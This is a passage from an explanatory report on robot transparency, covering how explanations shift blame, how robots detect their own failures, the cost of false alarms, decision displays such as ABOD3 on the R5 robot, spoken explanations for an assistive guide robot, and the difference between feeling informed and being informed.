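| Kim and Hinds | Not reduced | Reduced |
| Lyons | Increased | Reduced |
| Wortham and colleagues | Reduced | Increased |
| *Social Impact of Recharging Activity* | Reduced | Not mentioned |

Lyons is right that people blamed others less and that explanations mattered more with an autonomous robot. However, people blamed the robot more because of its autonomy. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, say that transparency moves credit and blame from the robot to humans, and welcome this because it puts the focus on what people do. But Kim and Hinds found this pattern when they made the robot less autonomous. Both accounts seem to have confused the experiment's two factors, autonomy and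 transparency. *Social Impact of Recharging Activity in Long-Term HRI* says that people blamed a robot less when it explained itself, which also contradicts Kim and Hinds's result.

Other researchers have found a similar effect of autonomy. According to NC State, people in an experiment by Furlough, Stokes and Gillan usually blamed the robot if they had been told that it was autonomous and that a human was only monitoring it. *Who is responsible?* (2025) adds that participants blamed an autonomous robot almost as much as the human, and a non-autonomous robot about as much as environmental factors. But it also cites a study in which people held partners more responsible when the partners seemed to have less agency, so the evidence is mixed.

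Without an explanation, a hospital nurse may blame the pharmacy for medicines that the lift delayed. In the Danish hospital basement, an explanation could have cleared a colleague suspected of leaving a box in a robot's way, or shown that the colleague was responsible. Designers should therefore judge an explanation by whether people blame the right party, not by whether they blame the robot less. According to Honig and Oron-Gilad's summary of Kim and Hinds, an explanation helps people assign blame accurately only if it fits what they already know; otherwise, they feel that they understand the system less.

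### Can a robot detect its own failures?

Theodorou and colleagues objected to alerts mainly because a robot may not recognise its own misbehaviour. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the lift one floor too early and stops outside a ward with the same layout as the right one. Its camera shows the kind of door it predicted, so its surprise is low and it reports a successful delivery. The robot's mistaken position on the map caused the error and also prevented the robot from detecting it.

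Some mistakes are not in the robot's model of the world. Honig and Oron-Gilad point out that a robot may not detect that it has broken a social norm. It might drive between a doctor and a relative who is hearing bad news while all its sensors read normal. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* that robots often miss people's errors too. If a pharmacist loads the wrong drawer, the robot may make the delivery correctly but bring the wrong medicine.

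In *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), the roboticist Erann Gat argued that designers should aim for robots that nearly always detect their failures rather than robots that never fail, because the first kind is much easier to build. Gat called detected failures "cognizant" failures. A robot that detects a failure can try something else.

Suppose a robot's usual method of finding the ward fails on 20% of runs, and its backup method fails 20% of the time when used. If the robot detects every failure of the first method, only 20% × 20% = 4% of runs fail overall. If it detects 90% of them, 2% of runs fail unnoticed and another 3.6% fail after the backup, for a total of 5.6%. If it detects only half, the total is 12%. Two mediocre methods can therefore make a fairly reliable robot, as long as it usually detects when the first has failed.

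The robot does not need to identify the cause of its failure. Engineers often distinguish a failure, which is a departure from correct behaviour, from the error in the system that led to it and the fault that caused the error. *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot* gives the example of a robot that lists the objects on a table but leaves out a white glue bottle. The omission is the failure, the error is that the software did not detect the bottle, and the fault might be an overexposed camera image. Anyone who compares the list with the table can spot the failure without knowing about cameras. Diagnosis is harder, and research cited by Honig and Oron-Gilad suggests that even trained roboticists often cannot tell what caused a failure from its symptoms.

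Gat's reply works only for failures that the robot can check. A barcode beside each ward door would let the robot detect the delivery to the wrong floor, because the barcode does not depend on the robot's map. No comparable check would detect the interruption of the doctor, and the best evidence there might be how people nearby react. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite video studies in which people responded to a robot's error by smiling, raising their eyebrows, and looking back and forth between the robot and an experimenter. A robot could use such reactions as a sign that it had surprised someone, although a hospital that analysed its nurses' expressions would face the EU's restrictions on emotion recognition. A button marked "What is it doing?" would collect some of the same information without a camera.

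If a robot detects a failure but cannot diagnose it, it should report the failure and say that it does not know the cause. For example, a hospital robot delivering medicines could report, "I have not reached the ward and do not know why." This is more useful than a guess, because the nurse knows to fetch the medicines and the engineer is not led to start with the wrong part.

### The cost of false alarms

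A robot that detects most of its failures can still send mostly false alerts. Suppose 1% of runs go wrong. A detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 10,000 runs:

- 100 go wrong, and the detector flags 90 of them
- 9,900 go well, and the detector flags 495 of them

Of the 585 alerts, 90 (about 15%) are correct, so roughly five in six are false. The detector is fairly accurate, but good runs outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so flagging even a small share of the good runs produces many false alerts.

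Reducing false alarms would help much more than catching more failures. Cutting the rate of wrongly flagged runs from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of alerts that were real to 65%, while catching all 100 failures would raise it only to 17%.

Another option is to have a second test confirm each alert. If this test were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alerts and only about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 77% of the remaining alerts would be real, but the robot would miss 19 failures in 100 instead of 10. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because conditions that cause errors in one test, such as glare from a wet floor, may well cause errors in the other.

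An alert that is usually false can still be worth checking. By the earlier figures, a check is worth the nurse's time whenever the chance of failure is above 10%, so a 15% chance is just enough. At 50 runs a day, the nurse would get about three alerts a day, with a real one roughly every other day.

That calculation assumes that the nurse keeps checking. Honig and Oron-Gilad warn that people may stop noticing a warning after long exposure to it. The robot could therefore send its less certain alerts to a list on the tablet and interrupt the nurse only when a failure is likely or would be serious. An experiment they describe suggests how to signal the difference. When a robot used light and sound to ask bystanders for help, people took the sound to mean that it needed help and the light to show how urgently. They preferred a more attention-grabbing signal for urgent requests and, for requests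 that could wait, a politer one that took account of how busy they were.

### Predicting what will surprise the user

To report the closed lift, the robot has to predict what the nurse expects. Even a perfect failure detector would not have reported the closure, because nothing had failed.

In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) propose that an autonomous agent working with people should anticipate when its next action will violate their expectations, and explain it beforehand. Most systems explain themselves only when someone asks. The paper lists situations that should prompt an explanation, including when an action differs from what the agent has done in similar cases, departs from an agreed plan, or seems to lead away from the goal. The detour round the lift fits the first and last of these.

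For the delivery robot, the method might work like this:

1. The route planner chooses the detour.
2. The robot estimates how likely the nurse would think this route was. If it used lift 2 on 95 of the last 100 runs to this ward, it might estimate 5% for anything else.
3. It calculates the nurse's surprise, which is 4.3 bits, and finds that this is above the limit.
4. Before it turns off the usual route, it sends: "Lift 2 is closed. Using lift 4. Arriving 3 minutes late."

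The estimate in step 2 is the weak point. Past runs are a reasonable guide to what a nurse expects if she has watched many of them, but not if she is on her first shift and has no usual route in mind. They are also a poor guide to what the porter who put the "out of order" sign on the lift expects. To allow for these differences, the robot would need to store some information about each person, which creates privacy risks.

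Whether a surprise is worth reporting also depends on how it changes what the user does. If the robot plays a new tune when it arrives, the nurse may be very surprised but will do nothing differently. A nurse who thinks the robot is lost may spend ten minutes fetching medicines that are already on their way. If the chance of that is 60%, the expected loss is six minutes, so a message that takes five seconds to read is well worth sending.

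Warning people about what may go wrong can also soften their reaction if it does. Honig and Oron-Gilad describe an online study in which people who had been warned about a robot's limitations rated it and its service more highly after a breakdown. The higher ratings do not show that these people understood the robot better. *Explanation to Avert Surprise* is mainly a framework and does not show that people work better with a robot that follows it.

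### Correcting the user's model

When a robot predicts that a plan will puzzle someone, it has to decide what to tell them. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) suggest giving only the facts that would change the person's mind about the plan. A full list of the facts behind the plan would consist mostly of things the person already knew or did not need.

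Their method uses two models, the robot's own and the one it believes the person has. Each includes the current situation, the goal, the possible actions and their costs. The robot's plan is the best one under its own model but not under the person's. An explanation is a set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan best there too. The robot looks for the smallest such set.

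Suppose the robot plans to use lift 4, which takes 6 minutes. As far as the robot can tell, the nurse's model is wrong in three ways. The nurse thinks that the 3-minute route by lift 2 is open, when it is closed. The nurse also thinks that the 5-minute route by the ramp is open, but builders have blocked it. The nurse thinks that the robot's battery is at 90%, when it is at 60%. The robot tries out possible corrections to the nurse's model.

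| Correction | Best route according to the nurse | Is the robot's plan the best? |
|---|---|---|
| Lift 2 is closed | Ramp, 5 minutes | No |
| The ramp is blocked | Lift 2, 3 minutes | No |
| The battery is at 60% | Lift 2, 3 minutes | No |
| Lift 2 is closed and the ramp is blocked | Lift 4, 6 minutes | Yes |

The smallest explanation is therefore "Lift 2 is closed and the ramp is blocked." It leaves out the battery, which doesn't affect the choice of route. The message "Lift 2 is closed" is also true, but it might not satisfy a nurse who knows about the ramp.

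The number of possible sets of corrections doubles with each difference between the models. Three differences give eight sets, but 20 give more than a million, so the robot needs shortcuts to avoid trying them all.

The smallest explanation can also stop working when the person learns something new. Suppose there is a lift 6, which would take 4 minutes but is too narrow for the robot. The nurse believes lift 6 is out of service, so the explanation does not mention it. An hour later the nurse sees someone using it, and the robot's route looks foolish again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation, which still holds whatever other differences between the two models the person discovers. Here it would add that lift 6 is too narrow.

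Model reconciliation depends on the robot's estimate of what the person believes, and on the person choosing routes roughly as the planner does. It also assumes that the robot's model is correct. If lift 2 was repaired an hour ago but nobody updated the control system, the robot will explain its detour by telling a nurse that the lift is closed, even if the nurse correctly believes it is open. The nurse needs a way to reply that the lift is open again, and the robot needs a way to check.

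### When the robot contradicts a person's memory

*Who Should I Believe?* (Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues, 2025), a study from Uppsala University, examines how people react when they cannot tell whether their own model or the robot's is wrong. In the study, 176 people watched a video online of a healthcare robot in a family home. The robot tells a user that it is 4 pm and time for their medication, but the user remembers the time as 5 pm. Participants imagined being the user, decided when to take the medication, and gave possible reasons for the discrepancy.

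The video had four versions. In the two with high transparency, the robot answered the user's doubts with a detailed explanation and its records, which mentioned an iPad and the family's shared account. In the other two, it only stated the time. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was, for example whether it greeted the user and showed empathy.

The explanation had a large effect on what people thought had happened.

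| Most likely reason, according to participants | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The user had made a mistake | 50% | 22% |
| Someone else had changed the information | 5% | 35% |
| The robot was at fault | 20% | 19% |

The robot's explanation had much less effect on what participants decided to do. Among those who chose either 4 pm or 5 pm, 63% followed the robot when it gave an explanation and 73% when it did not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The robot's sociability made no significant difference either. In total, 113 people chose the robot's time and 53 chose the user's. Some followed the robot even though they suspected that it had malfunctioned or that someone had interfered with it.

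The researchers see this as a tendency towards overtrust. That word may be too strong for the group as a whole, because the video did not reveal the correct time, and believing a written schedule over one's memory is often sensible. But it fairly describes people who thought the schedule was wrong and followed it anyway. Only one participant chose not to take the medication, and nine chose "other", which might have included checking the packet or calling a pharmacist. Both the robot and the questionnaire presented the decision mainly as a choice between two times. A better robot would have said that someone had changed the schedule and advised the user to check with the pharmacist before taking anything.

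In Kim and Hinds's experiment, explanations made people blame others less, but here an explanation made people much more likely to think that someone else was responsible, presumably because it mentioned a shared account. In both experiments, explanations did little or nothing to reduce blame on the robot. The effect of an explanation on blame seems to depend on its content, so researchers should not expect transparency in general to shift blame in one direction.

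The study used scripted videos about a fictional user, so nobody's health was at risk. People might be more careful with their own medication, or more used to obeying a device that had been right every day for a year.

### What to say after a failure

When something goes wrong, people need to know enough to deal with it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what information helps non-experts work out why a household robot has failed to pick something up and how to fix the problem. The most effective explanations described the context of the failure and what the robot had already done. For the delivery robot, "I could not open the drawer" would be less useful than "I reached the ward and unlocked the drawer, but something is stopping it from sliding out." From the second message, the nurse can tell that the lock is working and where to look.

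Other studies in Honig and Oron-Gilad's review also support using specific messages. When a domestic robot did not understand an instruction, people preferred it to ask a specific question. A general statement that it had not understood confused them because they could not tell which part to rephrase. In another study, a robot that said exactly what help it needed got faster and more accurate help than one that asked in general terms.

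Where the explanation appears matters too. In one experiment, inexperienced people had to deal with robot failures while doing another task, using either a smartphone app or a simple set of lights and buttons. With the app, they could find out what was wrong, identify solutions and divide their time more sensibly. Bystanders as well as the operator can see a light on the robot, but only if they are looking at it, and it can convey only a simple message. Text on a phone can give more detail, but the user has to look away from the robot to read it, which may be dangerous if the robot is still moving.

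Robots should be careful about blaming people when something goes wrong. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite one experiment in which people trusted a robot less after it blamed someone for a failure. In another, people found a robot less friendly and less competent when it blamed them, even though they probably knew they had caused the problem. "A bed is blocking the corridor" gives the nurse all the information needed to clear the way. "A porter left a bed in the corridor" adds an accusation that the robot may be unable to support. But the robot should still explain the cause, even if this might hurt someone's feelings, because otherwise the same thing would happen again.

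An apology such as "sorry about the delay" doesn't explain what caused the delay, though it can make a robot seem more competent and likeable. In one experiment, however, participants rated a robot that apologised and moved on as less likeable and less intelligent than either a robot that ignored its failure or one that worked with the person to fix it.

Most of this evidence comes from indoor experiments with one person at a time and little at stake. Only a few of the 52 studies Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed looked at unplanned failures. Participants had seldom relied on the robot for anything they needed, and none of the studies focused on people over 75, who are among the most likely to have a care robot.

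### Detecting failures with vision-language models

Until recently, engineers had to write a separate check for each failure they could foresee. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, offer a more general check. For example, a robot can send the model a camera image with the question "Is the gripper holding the cup?"

*REFLECT* (Liu, Bahety and Song, 2023) was an early system for explaining robot failures with a language model. It turns what the robot saw, what it heard and how it moved into a written summary of the task. The language model uses this summary to find where the task went wrong and why, and a planner uses the explanation to correct the mistake. Sound can be important because the robot may hear something hit the floor while its camera is pointing elsewhere.

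In *AHA* (2024), Duan and colleagues trained a vision-language model to recognise robot failures. Examples of robots failing are scarce, so they altered successful simulated demonstrations, for instance by making the gripper lose its hold or go to the wrong object. Because they knew what they had changed, they could label each example with the correct explanation. The trained model detected and explained failures better than general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, including in tests with robots and tasks it had not seen in training.

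A separate model that examines the robot's camera images partly answers the objection that a robot cannot recognise its own mistakes. It does not rely on the robot's map, so it might read the sign outside a ward and detect that the robot has gone to the wrong one. However, it has only these images to work from, and it can give a fluent, convincing explanation that gets the cause of a failure wrong.

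Test results for such models can understate the share of alerts that will be false in use. If half the video clips in a test show failures, a detector that catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes will be right in 95% of its alerts. On the hospital's robots, where only 1% of runs go wrong, the same detector will be right in only 15% of its alerts. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of successful runs the detector wrongly flags and how often the hospital's own robots fail.

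The hospital could also use the model only on runs that are already late. If 30% of late runs have gone wrong, 89% of the alerts will be correct. However, this would miss the robot that delivered the medicines on time but to the wrong ward.

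## Showing decisions as they are made

The robots in the Danish hospital basement were working as designed when they stopped, so an alert would not have helped the staff. They lacked a view of the decision itself, such as a screen on which "give way" lit up each time a robot stopped for a person.

In 2017 Wortham and colleagues tested a display of this kind with their robot R5, a small, cheap machine on tracks. Their program, ABOD3, draws the robot's plan as a diagram and lights up each part as the robot uses it.

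### How R5 chooses what to do

R5 searches a space for people, as a robot might after a building collapse or in a commercial cold store. It runs on a reactive plan, which is a ranked list of things the robot might do, called drives, each with a condition attached, called a releaser. The robot keeps checking the releasers and acts on the highest-ranked drive whose releaser is true, rather than working out a series of steps in advance as a route planner does. R5 has six drives, listed here from highest priority to lowest.

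| Drive | Condition that releases it | What R5 does |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | R5 is close to an obstacle and is not busy confirming a person | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current, perhaps on a steep slope | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | R5 is moving but its head is not scanning | Starts scanning for obstacles |
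| Detect Human | R5 has travelled a set distance since it last confirmed a person, something is close ahead, and a sensor registers heat | Moves about and flashes coloured lights, to get a person to move in front of it |
| Emergency Avoid | Sensors at its corners detect a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | R5 is not asleep | Drives around, slowing down and steering away from obstacles |

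Sleep is at the top of the list, but its priority varies. It starts very low and rises steadily until R5 has slept. R5 sleeps only beside an obstacle because people might trip over it in the open.

A drive may take several actions to complete, and a higher-ranked drive can interrupt it. Suppose R5 is flashing its lights at someone when a toy jams its tracks. The motors draw more current, so Protect Motors takes over from Detect Human, and R5 stops and signals for help.

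The software that chooses R5's actions also reports when each part of the plan runs, succeeds or fails, and R5 sends these reports to ABOD3 over Wi-Fi. According to Theodorou and colleagues, each part of the plan flashes on the diagram when R5 uses it, glows more brightly if R5 has used it often, and then dims over a period that the user sets. The display thus shows both what R5 is doing now and what it was doing a few seconds ago. This works because R5 has a plan that people can read, which many newer robots lack.

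Suppose R5 is crossing a room and comes across someone standing still.

| What happens | Drive in control | What ABOD3 would highlight |
|---|---|---|
| R5 crosses the open floor | Roam | Roam glows |
| Its head stops scanning while it is still moving | Moving So Look | Moving So Look flashes, and Roam stays bright |
| The person's legs are close ahead, and the sensor registers heat | Detect Human | Detect Human lights up, and Roam starts to dim |
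| The person steps sideways, and the sensor registers heat again | Detect Human | Detect Human stays bright, and Roam is dark |
| R5 has confirmed the person and drives off | Roam | Roam lights up again, and Detect Human fades |

R5 does not immediately repeat the routine, although the person is still warm and close by, because it has not yet travelled the set distance. Without that condition, it might keep flashing its lights at the first person it met and never search the rest of the building.

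### Two experiments with R5

In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute online video of R5 in a pen with some objects and a researcher. For 23 of them, the video also showed ABOD3, with only the top levels of the plan visible and no explanation of what the diagram meant. In the second, 55 adults watched the real robot for several minutes at a science centre in Bristol. The researchers turned on a large monitor showing ABOD3 for some periods and turned it off for others.

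Participants then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the researcher in the pen was doing. A marker who did not know each participant's group gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for accuracy, so a participant could score up to 6.

| Result | Video only | Video and display | Live robot only | Live robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
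| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Rating of its intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The gain in accuracy was large in both experiments, at about 0.9 standard deviations, and statistically significant (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). Scores varied more among people who had the display, so the display probably helped some of them much more than others.

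The display did not significantly change how intelligent people thought R5 was. In the video experiment, people who saw the display were more likely to say the robot was thinking, though the result was only just significant (p = 0.05). The difference was smaller with the live robot and could easily have been due to chance. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people less likely to describe R5 in such terms. They suggest that people assume that moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many steps it took. These results are some evidence against the worry that a companion robot will seem to have less of a mind once people can see how it works, although R5 is not a companion.

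### What people still got wrong

With the display, people still scored less than 60% on average. Even some with degrees in science or engineering misunderstood the robot. One thought it was making a 3D map and might be about to throw something into a bucket. Others thought it was looking for certain colours or heading for a black spot in a picture. Wortham and colleagues conclude that people without an accurate model make up a plausible story from whatever is around the robot.

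People also missed information on the display. ABOD3 highlighted "Sleep" whenever R5 stood still with its lights off, but only one of the 23 people who saw this in the video gave sleep as the reason it stopped. The wording of the question was part of the problem, because R5 also paused briefly to scan and most people thought the question was about those pauses. After the researchers reworded the question for the second experiment, six people answered correctly.

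The labels on the display may account for much of the improvement. Someone who sees "Detect Human" light up can write that the robot is looking for people without understanding when or how it does so. A third group given a printed list of the six drives would have shown how much the live highlighting added. It would also have helped to ask for predictions, such as what R5 would do if a dog walked into the pen.

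The experiments have other limits:

- Participants watched R5 but did not use it. They never had to decide whether to rely on it, so the results do not show whether the display would improve such decisions.
- R5 has only six drives, which fit on one screen. A hospital robot might have dozens.
- One person marked all the answers, so there was no check on whether a second marker would have agreed.
- The paper counts the reworded question about stopping in the second experiment, which should raise the maximum score to 8, but it still reports the results out of 6.

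### Would a decision display make the other two aims unnecessary?

People still need reliability figures and alerts even if they can see every decision as the robot makes it. For example, R5's heat sensor responds to any warm body, so R5 can mistake an animal for a person.

Suppose R5 searches a collapsed building and meets 10 people and 20 cats and dogs. If it confirms 9 of the people and 12 of the animals as human, only 9 of its 21 confirmations (43%) are right. The "Detect Human" display is accurate each time, because R5 is running that routine. But a rescue team that saw only the display might dig for a cat, believing it was a person. The team also needs a reliability figure showing that fewer than half of R5's confirmations are people.

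A broken sensor is harder still to notice. If the heat sensor stopped working, R5 would never release Detect Human, and the display would show the robot roaming, as it would in an empty building. Viewers would have to notice that Detect Human never appeared. R5 could catch the fault by testing its sensor on a warm object before each search and showing an alert if the test failed.

A decision display can also reveal problems that an alert would miss. In a later paper, Wortham and colleagues mention that the glow helps developers find parts of a plan that keep triggering and interfering with each other. For example, Emergency Avoid might back R5 away from a wall and Roam might drive it forward again, over and over. Both drives would be working as designed, so R5 would have no failure to report, but anyone watching the display would see their labels light up in turn.

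A decision display mainly explains the robot's ordinary behaviour, and only to people who are looking at it. Decision transparency therefore cannot replace the other two aims, and the 2017 definition is right to include all three.

### What the robot is doing, why, and what will happen next

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model offers a way to combine these kinds of information in one display. Chen and colleagues proposed it in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory. It draws on the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each of these:

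1. the agent's current goals, status and actions
2. its reasoning, including the conditions and constraints that affect its choice
3. the outcome it projects, with the uncertainty and the chance of failure

In the collapsed building, R5's display would show "Detect Human" at level 1. Level 2 would add "something warm is 40 centimetres ahead", and level 3 would add "9 of the last 21 confirmations were people". A level 3 display would warn the rescue team about the cats because, under the model, explaining a decision includes giving its uncertainty. The version of ABOD3 used in the experiments gave people little information beyond level 1.

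Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles, and for each mission a software agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. In three of every eight missions the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so participants had to work out when to overrule it. Each participant did some missions with level 1 information, some with levels 1 and 2, and some with all three levels.

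Participants performed better when they had more levels of information. They also trusted the agent more and found the system easier to use, with no increase in workload or response time. Because the agent was wrong so often, the increase in trust would be worrying if people had not also made better decisions.

This is stronger evidence than the R5 experiments on one point, because participants had to act on what they saw. It also helps explain why Wright and colleagues found so little benefit from showing more of a robot's reasoning, since their participants had no recommendation to accept or reject. But Mercado and colleagues' participants had a screen in front of them and a plan to assess. A nurse looking after a patient might not have time to read three levels of information.

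### Diagrams, speech, phones, lights and movement

A robot can communicate the same decision through a diagram, a spoken sentence, a light or a change in its path. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025) compares these channels by how much information they can carry and whether they can carry several messages at once. It advises choosing a channel that people already know and that does not compete with what they are doing. Someone who needs their eyes for a task will probably do better with sound.

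| Format | What it does well | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Diagram on a screen | Shows many parts of a plan at once, and what the robot did recently | People have to look at it and understand the labels |
| Speech | Reaches people who cannot see or are looking elsewhere | Gives one message at a time, and may suggest that the robot can hold a conversation |
| Augmented reality on a phone | Puts the plan beside the robot in the camera's view | People need the app and a free hand |
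| Projection onto the floor | Shows the robot's route where it will drive | Hard to see in bright light or on dark or shiny floors |
| Status light | Shows a simple state at a glance | Carries few messages, and people must learn what they mean |
| Legible motion | Shows where the robot is heading, without extra equipment | Gives no reasons, and may make the robot less efficient |

Walker notes that a robot that has finished its job can look the same as one that is waiting for a moment. Even a single light that stays on whenever the robot's program is running would show which is which. It would show the visitor in the hospital corridor that the delivery robot was still working, though not what it was waiting for. R5's coloured lights, by contrast, were meant to get people to move, and the researchers had to ask participants what they thought the flashing meant.

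Speech can convey much less information than a diagram in the same time. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a robot with a reactive plan may call on parts of it thousands of times a minute. Suppose R5 makes 2,000 such calls a minute and speaks 150 words a minute. At three words per call, it could announce only 50 of them, or one in 40. The designers of a talking robot therefore have to choose the few calls that matter enough to announce.

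Even so, speech can work well. Wortham and Rogers (2017), in *The Muttering Robot*, had a robot say aloud which behaviours it was selecting. In their initial experiments, this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display had, but made no significant difference to their emotional response.

Speech risks making people too confident that they understand a robot. In the 2018 doctoral thesis *Using Other Minds*, Wortham reports that people who watched a talking robot on video were much more confident that they understood it. Yet average accuracy never exceeded 59% in any of the thesis's experiments, whether the robot had a visual display or a voice. Wortham suggests that talking robots might deceive people more easily than silent ones.

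A robot's appearance can also affect how much people learn from a display. When Wortham gave the robot a simple bee-like cover, people found it more intelligent and likeable, although it behaved in almost the same way. They understood it somewhat better too, perhaps because they watched it more closely. But the cover drew attention away from the display of the robot's decisions, so the display helped them less.

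### A decision display on a phone

A screen beside the robot is not always practical, so in 2019 Alexandros Rotsidis, Wortham and colleagues put ABOD3 on a phone. The user points the camera at R5 and draws a box around it, and the app shows the robot's drives next to it in the picture. Because the screen is small, the app shows only the top levels at first, and the user taps a drive to see more. Several people can use the app at the same time.

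The researchers tested the app with 45 people, 22 of whom used it while watching R5. Those 22 rated the robot as more alive, livelier and friendlier than the others did, but were no more likely to say that it was thinking. Several people without the app called R5 "he", but nobody with it did, so it is unclear whether the app made R5 seem more like a living thing or less.

People with the app were also more willing to trust a robot like R5 in their homes. Of the 20 in each group who answered this question, 17 with the app said yes, compared with 11 without it. The researchers suggest that people with the app could see that R5 had no recording equipment. However, one person in each group wrote that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures".

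The study does not show whether the extra trust was justified. The researchers published some of people's descriptions of what R5 was doing but, unlike in 2017, did not score them. People may have trusted R5 more because they understood it better, or because the app was fun to use.

### A robot guide dog that talks

A blind person following a robot cannot use a diagram and may have no hand free for a phone. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) studied spoken explanations from a four-legged robot that led people along a hallway past chairs and pedestrians. A language model used information about obstacles, and in some versions the planned route, to produce comments of up to eight words, such as "Chair on left, moving right".

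Twelve people took part. Two were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten were sighted and wore eye masks. Everyone tried three versions and rated each one from 1 to 5.

| What the robot talked about | Time between comments | Satisfaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles only | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Obstacles and planned route | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles and planned route, using a longer record of what the camera had detected | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

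People were significantly more satisfied with the second version than with the third. They also trusted the robot more with the second version (3.81 against 3.49), but this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The difference in satisfaction between the first two versions was not significant either, so the benefit of hearing about the route is uncertain.

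The third version probably talked too much. Eight words every two seconds is 240 words a minute, which is faster than most people speak. Even at three seconds, the robot could be talking at 160 words a minute. The third version also used a longer record of obstacles, so the study cannot show for certain that the pace was the problem, but sighted participants complained about the pace.

The two blind or visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded. Young and colleagues suggest that these participants needed frequent updates to keep track of where they were. They liked hearing about an obstacle when it was far away and again when it was near. They also preferred words such as "near" to exact distances, while some sighted people wanted the figures. Two people are too few to settle this, but the differences suggest that sighted people in eye masks are a poor substitute for blind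 users when designers decide how much a robot should say.

Participants liked comments in which the robot named an obstacle and then said how it would get round it. They trusted the robot more when it did what it had announced. This is a sensible reason for trust, because they could check each comment against the robot's next movement.

Both blind or visually impaired participants also trusted the robot more because it sounded definite, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". This trust was less justified, because the two versions that described the route sometimes announced turns that did not exist. The robot also could not detect walls or support beams, and some people had minor collisions with them. Definite wording made the comments easier to follow, but it didn't show which ones were likely to be wrong. A robot could say "possible turn ahead" when its position estimate was uncertain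 and use definite wording otherwise.

Mercado and colleagues found that more information did not increase workload, while the sighted people in the guide-dog study felt overloaded. The difference may be due to who controlled the pace. Someone at a screen can look at the reasoning only when they need it, but a person holding a robot's harness hears every comment. Walker warns that too much status information, or badly timed alerts, can make a robot a hazard. A guide robot could therefore announce only obstacles and turns, and explain its reasons when asked.

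### Feeling informed and being informed

Young and colleagues measured people's satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the robot. The two ratings were very closely correlated (0.95), but neither measures whether people understood what the robot was doing. Researchers often rely on such ratings because they are easy to collect.

Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots*, developed a standard questionnaire for this purpose, the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS). They started with 64 statements and kept 26, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements form three groups:

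- illegibility, such as "The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"
- explainability, such as "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions"
- predictability, such as "The robot's behavior is predictable"

In the first of two experiments, 322 people looked at pictures of a robot on its way to a charging station. In the second, 901 people answered in English, German or Italian after watching a video of a humanoid robot called Pepper. Those who saw a version designed to be more transparent rated it about two points higher on average. The scale can therefore detect a clear difference between designs in a video, but the researchers did not test it on people interacting with a robot in person. They also found signs that speakers of the three languages interpret some statements differently, so anyone comparing average scores between countries should be careful.

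TOROS measures whether a robot seems transparent. Someone convinced that R5 is making a map could strongly agree that "It is clear to me what the robot does" and get a high score, whether or not it is making one. People's impressions also differed from the robot's actual behaviour in the picture experiment, where the researchers separately varied how well the robot explained itself and how predictable it was. Better explanations raised people's ratings of its predictability more than making it more predictable did.

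It is still worth measuring whether people feel they understand a robot. A nurse who finds the delivery robot mysterious may avoid it even if she can predict its behaviour well. But a design that makes people feel informed without informing them encourages overtrust, and it would score well on a questionnaire about feelings. In the live R5 experiment, the display raised the share of people who said they understood the robot's objective to 89%, while their average accuracy reached only 59%. The two figures measure different things, since accuracy also covered the lights and the researcher's role, but they suggest that some people were more confident than they should have been.

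Researchers can check for this by giving people TOROS together with questions that have right answers. For the delivery robot, they might ask nurses what it will do if someone leaves a bag beside it, then test their predictions by leaving one there.

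## Whether an explanation matches the decision

People can also be confident and wrong because the explanation they received was false. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. Suppose the delivery robot stops near a trolley parked against the wall because a sensor has registered the reflection of a ceiling lamp in the wet floor as an obstacle. "I stopped because of the trolley" is plausible but not faithful, and staff who believe it will move the trolley and find that the robot still doesn't go. The faithful explanation is "I stopped because of a reflection on the floor", but a porter who sees nothing in the way may take it for an excuse.

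### Where the words come from

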